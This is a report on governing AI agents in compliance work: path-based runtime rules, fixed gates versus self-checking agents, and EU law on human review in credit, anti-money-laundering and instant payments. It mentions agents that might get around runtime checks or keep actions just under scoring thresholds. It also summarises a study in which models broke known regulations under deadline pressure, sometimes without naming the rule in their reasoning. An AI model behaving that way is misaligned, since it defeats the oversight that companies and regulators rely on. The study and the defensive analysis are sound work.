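*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how developers build responsible-AI safeguards into AI systems. In one approach, called "compliance as code", engineers translate requirements into machine-readable rules. Before each release, software checks the new version's configuration and test results against these rules and blocks any version that fails. The review found many prototypes and controlled experiments but few trials in long-term production use.

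### Judging a sequence of actions

A check before release cannot show everything an agent will do, because the agent may take different steps each time it performs the same task. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) therefore propose "policies on paths", rules for judging a proposed action together with everything the agent did before it. All three work with Kyvvu, a company developing such a system.

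In their model, an agent A has already taken a sequence of steps P and now proposes an action s. The company also keeps a shared record Σ of relevant facts about all its agents. A rule is a function

π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1,

where the number is the probability that the action would break the rule. Ordinary access control is a special case that considers only who the agent is and what type of action it proposes. It returns 0 if the action is on the agent's permitted list and 1 otherwise, whatever happened earlier. An instruction in the agent's prompt is not a rule in this sense. It makes violations less likely but cannot stop one.

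Suppose the retailer's customer-service agent may read complaints and may email couriers. The retailer labels data from 0 (public) to 5 (most sensitive), and a complaint that mentions a customer's illness is at level 4. Following one of the paper's examples, the retailer adopts a rule against leaks. When the agent proposes to send something outside the company, the rule returns the highest level of data read so far, divided by 5. For any other action, it returns 0. (The labels and numbers here are invented.)

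| Proposed step | Access control | Highest level read so far | Score under the leak rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the delivery schedule, level 1 | Permitted | 0 | 0 |
| Read the complaint, level 4 | Permitted | 1 | 0 |
| Email the courier | Permitted | 4 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

Access control permits both reading the complaint and emailing the courier, but the two actions together may leak medical data. If the agent had not read the complaint, the same email would have scored only 0.2. But the rule returns 0.8 even if the email says only "please redeliver on Tuesday", so it would raise many false alarms unless something also checked the email's text.

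The company combines the scores of all its rules into one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

If a second rule gives the email a score of 0.3, the combined score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. The software then allows the action, pauses it (for instance to ask a person) or blocks it, depending on thresholds the company has set. The formula gives the true probability of a violation only if the rules fail independently. It also puts companies with many rules at a disadvantage, since twenty rules that each return 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.64. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores could block an action that no single rule would block.

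The paper also proposes that each company set a budget for the expected number of violations across all its agents. The model is flawed here because it counts each task only by the score of its last step. If the customer-service agent emails the medical data and then files an internal note, the leak rule returns 0 for the note, so the leak isn't counted. The budget also isn't usable yet, because nobody has checked the scores against real violation rates. Kyvvu's own system treats the scores as measures of severity. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

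The shared record matters when a violation involves more than one agent. For example, a bank must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its traders. If an advisory agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, the two together may break this rule even though each stays within its own permissions.

Other designs also judge sequences of actions. *ToolGuardian* (2026) can block network communication after an agent has read sensitive local data, even if each action is allowed on its own. In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026), the recorded sensitivity of a session can rise but never fall, so an agent that has opened one confidential file stays restricted until the session ends. *Sapien* (2026) instead has the company describe the permitted sequences, and allows a step only if that step and those before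 it match the start of a permitted sequence. It uses a language model to evaluate conditions written in ordinary language, so it still depends partly on a model's interpretation.

All these checks work only if the agent's actions pass through them. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent able to write and run code might get around the check. An agent that could see its own scores might also learn to keep every step below the threshold.

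### A fixed gate and an agent that checks itself

Kaptein and colleagues insist that a rule always give the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can repeat the decision. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) follows this principle and describes a gate outside the agent that returns "deny", "review" or "allow". If any prohibition applies, the gate returns "deny", even if other rules permit the action. If a required document is missing, outdated or unsigned, or if no rule covers the action, the case goes to a person. A language model may propose the action, but it has no part in the gate's decision.

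In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) have the agent check its own compliance with rules. Before each consequential action, software puts the relevant rules into the agent's prompt, from company-wide rules down to temporary ones for emergencies. The agent reasons about whether the action complies, then proceeds, changes its plan or escalates. The paper compares the agent to an employee who understands the company's rules and follows them without being watched. One advantage is that the agent can correct its plan. In one scenario, an agent about to contact an unapproved supplier chose an approved one instead.

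The published results are hard to compare because the tests differed so much.

| | VeriWeave, generated cases | VeriWeave, legal scenarios | Self-checking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 60,000 cases | 150 cases | 40 runs of 4 scenarios |
| Material | Synthetic actions in five sectors | Invented cases based on EU and Austrian law | One supply-chain workflow, with varied wording |
| Correct decisions | 98.9% | 80% | 95% |
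| Errors | No action wrongly allowed | 30 sound actions sent to review | 2 non-compliant conclusions |

The 60,000 cases mainly show that the gate works as designed, since the program that supplied the correct answers used the same logic about evidence and review. The 150 legal scenarios are more informative because two people labelled them independently. The two people would have allowed 80 actions, denied 50 and sent 20 to review. VeriWeave sent 50 to review because its developers had written a more cautious policy than the two people thought necessary, and the gate applied that policy faithfully.

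On the same 150 scenarios, the language model Gemma 4 31B agreed with the two people in 97.3% of cases. It allowed nothing that they would have stopped and sent only 24 cases to review, so a model that performs this well can save reviewers a lot of work. But Gemma took an average of 1.34 seconds per case, too long for the one-second limit on the courier file, while VeriWeave took about a hundredth of a second in a separate speed test. The two people agreed on all 150 cases, which suggests that the cases were fairly clear-cut.

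The self-checking agent made the right decision in 38 of 40 runs, and all 19 of its escalations were justified. Bandara and colleagues describe this as "zero false escalations", but that figure doesn't count missed escalations, and the agent missed one of the 20 it should have made. In that run, it handled a purchase order that required human approval because it exceeded $10,000. A fixed gate could have caught this by comparing the order's value with the limit. One miss in 20 is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from below 1% to about 25%.

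Bandara and colleagues conclude that reasoning inside the agent produces more consistent compliance than outside enforcement. Their experiment cannot show this because it did not include outside enforcement for comparison. They also did not systematically test whether someone could manipulate the agent into breaking rules. They recommend adding a fixed check where an application needs complete certainty, which seems right for spending limits and similar rules. The model's reasoning is more useful for cases that the people who wrote the rules did not anticipate.

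### When agents break rules they know

An agent can check itself only if it follows the rules in its prompt. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested whether twelve language models would do so, each acting as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company. The assistant had to recommend a toner cartridge supplier and had instructions to keep costs down. An environmental regulation covered the purchase. The cheapest supplier with the relevant certificate charged $5,200, while the cheapest without it charged $2,800 and delivered faster.

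The experiment combined three wordings of the regulation with four levels of enforcement, from no mention of a fine to a large and likely one. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across the models. These figures make the models look less compliant than they were, because certification was not mandatory under one of the wordings. When the regulation was a clear command and the prompt mentioned no fine, ten models always complied and the other two complied in 96% and 83% of runs.

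Mentioning a small fine made some models less likely to comply. The prompt described an audit as "unlikely but possible" and set the fine at $2,400. The researchers estimated the expected fine at $480, far less than the extra $2,400 that a certified supplier cost. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% of runs, and returned to 100% when the fine was large and likely. Five of the twelve models complied every time despite the small fine. A well-known study of daycare centres found a similar effect in people. Parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price.

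Deadlines had the largest effect. When an employee said the purchase was urgent, no model complied with the regulation in more than 9% of runs. In these runs, the fine was small, the regulation was stated neutrally, and the models had no general instruction to obey the law. When an instruction to follow all laws regardless of what the user asked was added, only Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to 100% compliance, and three models stayed at zero.

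In 96% of the 6,743 violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation it was breaking, so someone reading the reasoning could find most of them. In the rest, the reasoning cited only factors such as price or delivery time. Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest shares of these silent violations, although they were among the most compliant models overall. Asking "can you double-check that?" often led a model to correct itself.

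The experiment covers one kind of purchase and mostly open models, not the most capable ones available. It is still good evidence against relying on an agent's judgement to apply a rule that software outside the agent can check. A supplier either holds a certificate or doesn't, and a fixed software check would give the same answer however urgent the order was. Okamoto and colleagues recommend monitoring each transaction and sending rushed requests to human reviewers.

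### Which duties can become tests

The certificate rule is easy to automate because it leaves little to interpret. Duties under the AI Act usually combine parts that software can test with parts that require judgement.

| Duty | What software can test | What requires judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Articles 12 and 19) | Whether entries record the time and the system's version, and whether logs last six months | Which events matter for this system's risks, and whether six months is long enough |
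| Risk classification (Article 6) | Whether the documents name a listed use or mention profiling | Whether the system materially influences decisions, and what other uses are foreseeable |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Whether an assessment exists, and whether it is older than the current model | Whom the system could harm, how badly, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

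Logging is the easiest of the three to test, but checking it still takes some judgment. Article 19 requires companies to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. A hiring dispute may last longer than that, in which case a tool that only checks for the six-month minimum can approve a period that is too short.

Classification depends more on judgement. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act's criteria are often abstract and leave part of the assessment to the provider or deployer. Nannini and colleagues add that a provider has to consider what deployers will use its agent for, including unplanned uses it could reasonably foresee. Scanning the agent's code cannot identify those uses.

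Language models can still make a reasonable first attempt at classifying risk. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a system that retrieved relevant text before answering recognised 88% of high-risk scenarios, and 82% of the scenarios it labelled high-risk were correct. It did poorly at separating limited from minimal risk, which the Act does not define clearly. The test scenarios, which the researchers generated, were probably clearer than many real cases. The appliedAI study found that human experts also have trouble with classification.

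A fundamental rights impact assessment examines how the use of a system may affect people's rights. According to *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), Article 27 requires one from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain other high-risk systems. Working out whether the duty applies can be complicated but fairly mechanical, and software can follow the cross-references involved. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) use the example of a contractor that runs a region's gas supply for the local government, adapts a supplier's AI system and puts it into service under its own brand. The contractor may become a provider by doing this, but it does not have to assess fundamental rights, because Article 27 exempts this category of use.

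The content of the assessment is much harder to reduce to rules. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) argues that the assessment should be ongoing. Organisations should consider affected groups and alternatives before deployment, track errors and complaints during use, and update the assessment after a material change. Software can detect that an employer has replaced the model behind its hiring agent since the last assessment, but no existing rule determines how many qualified applicants with career breaks the new model is allowed to wrongly reject.

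A company can turn some of these judgements into tests by making them in advance. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, and *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes that providers may usually assess their own compliance. If a provider decides that its hiring agent must recognise at least 95% of qualified applicants in every age group, software can check this every day. Somebody still had to choose 95%, define "qualified" and decide to compare age groups instead of, say, people with and without disabilities. If any of these choices was poor, the software will apply it to thousands of applicants.

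### Ability and authority

One objection is that the line between testable rules and judgement only reflects what software could do until recently, and that a stronger model could read the documents, interview the staff, predict the harm and propose the threshold itself.

There is good evidence that AI models can assess compliance with AI rules. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings with those of legal experts on 120 extracts from the technical documentation of fictional high-risk systems. Three experts rated each extract's likely compliance with one article of the EU AI Act on a scale from 1 to 5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median on all but seven extracts. Later models are considerably more capable, so it would be unwise to base the case for human reviewers on the claim that models can't understand the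 law.

The experts agreed only moderately, scoring 0.651 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. One credit-scoring extract received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. A model that answers 5 matches the median, but this does not show that the dissenting expert was wrong. Some models were also too lenient. For example, o3 mini rated 54% of the extracts higher than the experts' median.

Compliance assistants vary in quality. Virgolin and colleagues put 110 questions about the Act to five specialist assistants and three general-purpose systems. In the harder version of the test, a simulated user said the first answer might contain errors, and only the revised answer was scored. Only two of the five specialist assistants consistently beat the general-purpose systems, though one of them scored highly on every measure. A company therefore cannot assume that a compliance assistant is better than an ordinary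 chatbot.

Becoming better than people at all these judgements would not by itself give models the authority to decide. A trainee lawyer may understand a contract better than the partner who signs it, but only the partner can commit the firm. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues build this distinction into their gate. It sends a software release to a person even when the team has supplied an approved change request, test results and a plan for undoing the change. Complete documents show that the team has met the conditions, but not that someone accountable has accepted the release. A better model could improve the documents, but someone accountable would still have to accept the release.

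People with authority don't have to decide every case themselves. They can delegate, as the retailer does when it lets its compliance agent release 980 files a day without review, but they remain answerable for delegating and can take the power back. Keeping the authority with a person also doesn't guarantee a better decision. If reviewers are worse than the model at assessing a case, their approval may be recorded without adding any scrutiny.

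The distinction matters most where a decision imposes risks on other people. A model might predict better than any official how many eligible families a new benefits system will wrongly reject. Someone must still decide whether to accept those rejections in return for faster payments to everyone else. That is a choice about how to treat the families, and a more accurate prediction does not determine who may make it. Research on automated governance offers little guidance on how to organise such decisions. Many of the studies that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed accept that human review is necessary, but few explain who is responsible or how that person's decision enters the workflow.

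## Credit scoring and bank customer checks

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns people's ability to oversee a system as a whole, and it usually doesn't specify whether anyone must look at a given case. Two other EU rules cover human involvement in individual decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to organisations that use computers to make important decisions about people, and courts have applied it to credit scores and the closing of drivers' accounts. Article 76(5) of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation applies to banks and other businesses that must check who their customers are.

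### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Although the article is worded as a right, the EU's highest court treats it as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if no customer objects.

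A company may still leave such a decision entirely to software if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still give their view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide at least the same rights.

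A person can therefore be involved at two points. If somebody takes a real part in the decision before it takes effect, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. Otherwise the company needs an exception, and a person reviews the case afterwards if the customer asks. Companies have a reason to prefer the first route because it also spares them extra duties to tell customers about the system's logic. If courts accepted an employee clicking "confirm" on every refusal as human involvement, companies could easily avoid the article.

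### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores, which estimate, for example, how likely a person is to repay a loan. It calculates them by comparing the person with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

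The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act, so OQ went to court. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that it is if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly, so the term can include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan when the score is too low. The score therefore affects the consumer significantly, even though the bank issues the refusal.

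The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not then have demanded the logic behind her score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not legally have made a decision. She could have asked the bank, but a bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Splitting the work between the two companies could therefore have left her without the explanation that is supposed to come with Article 22.

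The ruling depends heavily on how lenders behave. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about banks' reliance on it. The same score might not count as one if another lender treated it as a minor factor, and SCHUFA has little control over that. The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. It also did not ban credit scores, since one of the exceptions may apply. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provides an exception, because the relevant provision regulates the use of scores and not their calculation.

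A bank that buys a money-laundering risk score from a vendor is in much the same position as OQ's lender. If the bank runs its own compliance agent, the argument about the missing explanation is weaker, because the same company knows the method and makes the decision. A court would then have to examine how the bank's employees used the agent's output. The SCHUFA judgment offers little guidance on this, because the Court did not examine any loan officer's work.

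### Explaining an automated refusal

A customer who wants to contest a decision needs to know what produced it. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of CK, a customer in Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that treated her as unable to pay that amount. The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

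The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data, so that she could understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It might be sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An invented example is "you would have passed if you had lived at your address for two more years".

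Dun & Bradstreet had invoked trade secrets. According to the Court, a company that wants to withhold information on this ground must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in each case. National law may not generally exclude trade secrets from disclosure.

The judgment concerns customers, but an employee who reviews the software's decisions needs much of the same information. Without knowing why the software refused someone, the employee will struggle to tell whether the refusal was right.

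### Uber's two reviewers

Uber told the Amsterdam court of appeal that people had made the decision to close four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber explained that software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond what the software had found.

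The district court had accepted this explanation. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that both employees had to agree before an account was closed, and that the court regarded their work as "meaningful human intervention". The court did not investigate very far. Under Dutch civil procedure, a court treats one side's statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and EU Law Analysis (2021), a legal blog, notes that the drivers had not contested Uber's statement.

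In April 2023 the appeal court ruled against Uber on three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers, quotes the finding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the court considered this enough to make real human involvement plausible.

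On paper, the procedure was the same for all four. The interview mattered because it could give the reviewers information the software lacked, and because Uber could cite it in court, whereas a protocol only describes what employees should do.

The court also ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Ola's drivers wanted information about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how rides were allocated. Human involvement was less prominent in that dispute than whether these outputs significantly affected drivers. *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (Lomas, 2023) reports that the automated decisions the court identified at the two companies included ride assignment, pricing, ratings, fraud scores and deactivations.

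In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other driver deactivations. CNIL, the French authority that received the original complaint, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these included temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in any of them. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and plans to appeal. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that low ratings led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021 (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

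If the decision is upheld on appeal, even a temporary automatic block can fall under Article 22 when it cuts off someone's income. This could affect banks that freeze accounts before investigating. In a Dutch collective action, WIE International claims that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation also breach the article.

### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in a "digital omnibus" on data law, separate from the omnibus that postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the changes would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. One change would have let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. That would have helped banks, which may struggle to show that automation is necessary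 because they can always hire loan officers.

The member states' negotiators seem to have rejected the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) is dated 20 February, and in March EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes appeared to be gone from the Council's draft. The draft is not binding, and negotiators could bring the changes back. But the proposal had not yet altered Article 22, and in August Sterling still described the GDPR as banning decisions made solely by algorithms when they have a significant impact.

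### Decisions under the anti-money-laundering regulation

Banks have to establish who their customers are, what they want an account for and, where necessary, where their money comes from. This process, called customer due diligence, involves a lot of repetitive reading and comparing, which makes it an obvious job for an AI agent. Article 76(5) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) expressly allows banks to adopt decisions that result from automated processes or AI systems. It sets conditions, however. The system may use only data that the bank obtained through due diligence, and customers may obtain an explanation of a decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicion. In addition, three groups of decisions require "meaningful human intervention":

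- starting, refusing to start or maintaining a business relationship, such as an account
- carrying out or refusing an occasional transaction, meaning one outside a continuing relationship with the customer
- increasing or decreasing the due diligence measures that the bank applies to a customer

The list includes decisions in the customer's favour. A bank cannot let its agent open accounts on its own and pass only the refusals to a person, though many companies would probably design the process that way. The rule makes sense for money laundering checks, where wrongly accepting a customer can do more damage than wrongly refusing one.

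The list does not cover other work, so an agent may collect documents, compare them with registers, monitor transactions and rank alerts without a person taking part each time. The list also does not prevent an agent from delaying a regular customer's payment, because such a payment is not an occasional transaction, but Article 22 can still apply if the delay affects the customer significantly. Screening payments against sanctions lists is a separate matter with much tighter deadlines. Software may prepare a report of suspicion, but the bank's compliance officer must send it to the national financial intelligence unit, which analyses such reports. Banks that pool information to detect money laundering may share AI-generated material only if the process was under adequate human oversight.

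The phrase "subject to meaningful human intervention" could mean that a person has to consider every decision on the list, or, more loosely, only that a person can step in. Recital 150 gives some support to the looser reading, because lawmakers wrote there that banks should be able to adopt automated decision-making "as set out under Article 22". If a person has made a real contribution to a decision, it isn't solely automated and wouldn't need that permission.

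The stricter reading, which requires human intervention in every listed decision, fits the text of Article 76(5) better than one that requires it only on request. The condition applies to "any decision" on the list, whether or not a customer complains, and the intervention is meant to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate. Customers also have a separate right to challenge decisions, so a review only on request would add little. A cautious bank should plan to involve a person in each of these decisions. The regulation applies to banks from 10 July 2027, nearly five months before the AI Act's requirements for credit scoring.

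### One application from start to finish

Suppose a sole trader who imports ceramics applies online for a business account in September 2027. The bank uses an AI agent for most of the work and follows the stricter reading. (The case is invented.)

| Step | What the agent does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Collects her passport, business registration and a description of her trade | Nothing |
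| Identity | Compares the documents with official registers | Nothing, unless a mismatch may lead to a refusal |
| Risk level | Proposes closer checks because her main supplier is in a higher-risk country | Decide whether to increase the checks |
| Closer checks | Asks for invoices and proof of where her starting capital came from | Nothing |
| Account | Recommends opening or refusing the account | Decide, whichever way the recommendation goes |
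| Monitoring | Flags a series of unusual payments a year later | The compliance officer transmits any report of suspicion |
| Closure | Recommends ending the relationship | Decide whether to close the account |

A bank could easily overlook the third step because asking for a few more documents looks like routine administration. An agent might adjust the level of checks for hundreds of customers a day, but under Article 76(5) each increase or decrease is a decision that needs a person. The agent can then gather the evidence by itself. Since the file will contain the documents the agent selected, the person deciding about the account should be able to ask for more.

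If the bank refuses the account, the importer can demand an explanation and challenge the refusal. Article 76(5) does not specify who must answer her challenge. If she also applies for an overdraft and the bank relies strongly on an outside credit score, the SCHUFA reasoning applies to that score as well.

The importer's position is much weaker at the monitoring stage. The bank must not tell her that it is analysing her payments or has reported her, since a warning could help a criminal to hide the money. It must also hold a suspicious payment until it has filed its report. It may then make the payment, after assessing the risks, if the financial intelligence unit gives no contrary instruction within three working days. The importer may notice only that a payment is late. If the agent has misread an order of Christmas stock as an unusual flow of money, she cannot correct the mistake, and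 only the bank's staff can catch it before the report goes out.

### What counts as meaningful

Neither Article 22 nor Article 76(5) defines meaningful human involvement, but the cases suggest what a court would look at.

BDK Advokati conclude from the Uber case that a person reviewing an automated decision must have the power and competence to change it. An employee who can approve an AI agent's recommendation with one click but needs a manager's permission to depart from it does not have full authority over the outcome.

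The reviewer also needs the relevant information, which for the importer means the invoices and her own explanation as well as the agent's summary. BDK Advokati add that people should have a real opportunity to give their view before the company decides. The Uber judgment does not require an interview in every case, but Uber's lack of any contact with three of the drivers counted against it. A bank could address this concern fairly easily by asking the customer about the one fact the agent flagged.

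None of these rulings sets a minimum time for a review, but an employee needs enough time to consider the information in the file, and thirty seconds is not enough for forty pages. Difficult cases also take longer to review than easy ones, so an average of ten minutes is weak evidence of adequate review if the difficult cases get no more time than the easy ones.

Finally, the reviewer must have real influence on the result. Uber said that its employees had authority and that it instructed them, in its protocols, to look at other facts. It lost because it could not show that any of this had affected its decisions about the three drivers.

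### A reviewer who agrees 99% of the time

A reviewer can agree with an agent in 99% of cases and still pass all these tests. If the agent makes the right recommendation 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 99% of the time, and requiring more disagreement would force the reviewer to reject correct recommendations.

The overall agreement rate can also hide what happens to the people the agent recommends refusing. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, and the agent recommends accepting 9,800 and refusing 200. One reviewer overturns 100 of the refusals and follows all the other recommendations. Another upholds every refusal but rejects 100 applicants the agent recommended accepting. Both agree with the agent 99% of the time, but the first accepts half of the applicants the agent recommended refusing, and the second accepts none of them.

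The bank should therefore look at the refusals separately. A reviewer who agrees with 99% of the 200 refusals overturns two. If only two refusals were wrong, the reviewer may have found both, but if 20 were wrong, the reviewer found at most two of them. The agreement rate is the same either way, so the bank cannot tell which is true without an independent check of some of the refusals the reviewer upheld.

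Under the SCHUFA judgment, a very high rate of agreement with the agent's recommendations is still a legal risk. The Court of Justice concluded that banks relied strongly on the score because a low score almost always led to a refusal. It did not need to observe how loan officers reasoned. A reviewer who agrees with a recommendation may have reached the same answer independently, but an outsider cannot tell this from the rate alone. A bank whose staff uphold 198 of 200 refusals should therefore expect a court to ask for evidence of independent work. It could produce cases in which a reviewer requested another document, spoke to the customer or recorded a reason that was not in the agent's recommendation. Uber had no such evidence for three of the four drivers in its case.

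## Instant payments and automated trading

Instant payments and automated trades happen too fast for people to approve them one by one, unlike account applications, which a bank employee can take a day to review. An instant payment in euros has to arrive within ten seconds, and trading software can place thousands of orders in that time. Lawmakers have kept people involved by moving most of the human work to before the transaction. An employee investigates a customer or sets a limit, and software applies the result when the payment or order comes.

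### Ten seconds to clear a payment

The EU freezes the assets of people and organisations on its sanctions lists and forbids anyone to make money available to them. To comply, banks used software to compare the names of the payer and payee in each transfer with those lists, and an employee investigated possible matches. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), known as the Instant Payments Regulation, this practice flags a very high number of transfers, the large majority of which involve nobody on the lists.

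A false alarm delays an ordinary transfer, but the rules for instant transfers leave no time for a delay. The payee's bank must credit the money and confirm this within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, at any hour, any day of the year. If no confirmation arrives in time, the payer's bank must immediately return the money to the payer's account. An employee who needs five minutes to compare dates of birth therefore cannot clear a flagged payment before the deadline. Banks dealt with this by rejecting flagged payments, most of which were lawful.

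Suppose a bank sends 200,000 instant payments a day and its software flags one in 200 (these figures are invented). At five minutes each, the 1,000 alerts would take 83 hours to review, enough work for about eleven employees. The bank could hire eleven people, but the flagged payments would still have to wait for review and would no longer be instant. Escalation helped the retailer because a courier file could wait for the privacy officer.

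The number of instant transfers is also growing quickly. According to the European Payments Council, the industry body that writes the rules for euro transfers, the euro area had 10.1 billion of them in 2025, 73% more than the year before (EPC, 2026). That is an average of about 320 a second.

### Screening customers instead of payments

The regulation replaced checks on each payment with regular checks on customers. Since 9 January 2025, banks that offer instant transfers have had to compare their own customers with the EU's sanctions lists at least once every calendar day, and again immediately whenever a new or amended asset freeze takes effect. While a payment is under way, neither bank may check the payer or the payee against those lists again. Both have already been screened, each by their own bank.

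This works because whether a customer is on the list doesn't change from one payment to the next unless the list or the customer's details change. The employee who investigates a possible match also has better evidence, because the bank that holds the account has usually seen a passport, while a payment message contains little more than names and account numbers. Once the employee establishes that a dentist only shares a name with a listed arms dealer, the bank can record this and avoid stopping her next payment over the same match.

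Finextra's *Banks expect to lose millions in interest due to Sepa Instant* describes a survey in which two-thirds of banks planned to use AI to reduce false alarms in sanctions screening. A language model might assess an alert in two seconds, but it could not check the payee's date of birth against the sanctions list if that date was in another bank's records.

### The checks that remain

The payer's bank still checks that the account has enough money for each instant payment and that the payment doesn't exceed any limit the customer has set. Banks may also still apply money laundering rules, EU sanctions other than asset freezes, and sanctions from outside the EU, such as those of the United States. The regulation allows no extra time for these checks. If software flags a payment because of a US sanctions list, an employee still can't clear it in ten seconds, and the bank may reject it.

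One check leaves the decision to the payer. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before the payer authorises a transfer. *Instant Payments Regulation*, a summary by the European Central Bank, lists the possible results as "match", "close match", "no match" and "other". For a close match, the bank shows the payer the account holder's real name. If the names don't match, the bank warns that the money may go to someone else, but it must still let the payer continue. The ten seconds allowed for the transfer have not yet started, so the payer has time to telephone the payee and check. A payer who ignores a correct warning generally cannot hold the bank liable if the money goes to the wrong account.

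### What the change gives up

Under the old practice, two banks could check the same person, and one might catch a name that the other had missed. The regulation prohibits this second check against the EU's asset-freeze lists. If a bank wrongly clears a listed customer in the morning, all of that customer's instant payments pass the list check until somebody discovers the error. A wrong match persists in the same way, and it can block an innocent customer's whole account instead of one payment.

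When the EU adds a name to its sanctions list, banks must check their customers "immediately". The regulation doesn't define this in minutes, and an instant transfer can empty an account in seconds, before the bank has checked it. The regulation also doesn't specify what should happen to the account while an employee investigates a possible match.

Lawmakers relied on heavy penalties to make each bank careful. Member states must allow fines of at least 10% of a company's annual turnover for failures in customer screening, and at least €5 million for individuals. The regulation requires compensation between banks for failures in checking the payee's name, but it does not require a bank that missed a listed customer to compensate the bank at the other end, which had to rely on its screening.

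These losses are probably modest. Employees already could not look at an alert on an instant transfer before the deadline, so the check on each payment no longer involved human judgement. The customer check gives them a case they have time to investigate.

### What banks have reported since October 2025

The evidence so far does not show that the new method has made instant payments more reliable overall. In *Instant payments in transition towards a new normal*, Bergmann and Glowka, two economists at the German central bank, studied German banks' payments through TIPS, the euro area central banks' system for instant payments, from October 2024 to December 2025. They expected simpler sanctions checks to reduce failures, but the share of payments that failed stayed roughly constant, averaging 1.6% of those sent and 1.7% of those received.

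Under the regulation, some failures for regulatory reasons did become rarer, but timeouts became more common in October and November 2025, as the payee's bank had seven seconds to respond instead of 20. Bergmann and Glowka note that a bank that can't finish its checks in time may refuse the payment or not answer, to limit its own risk.

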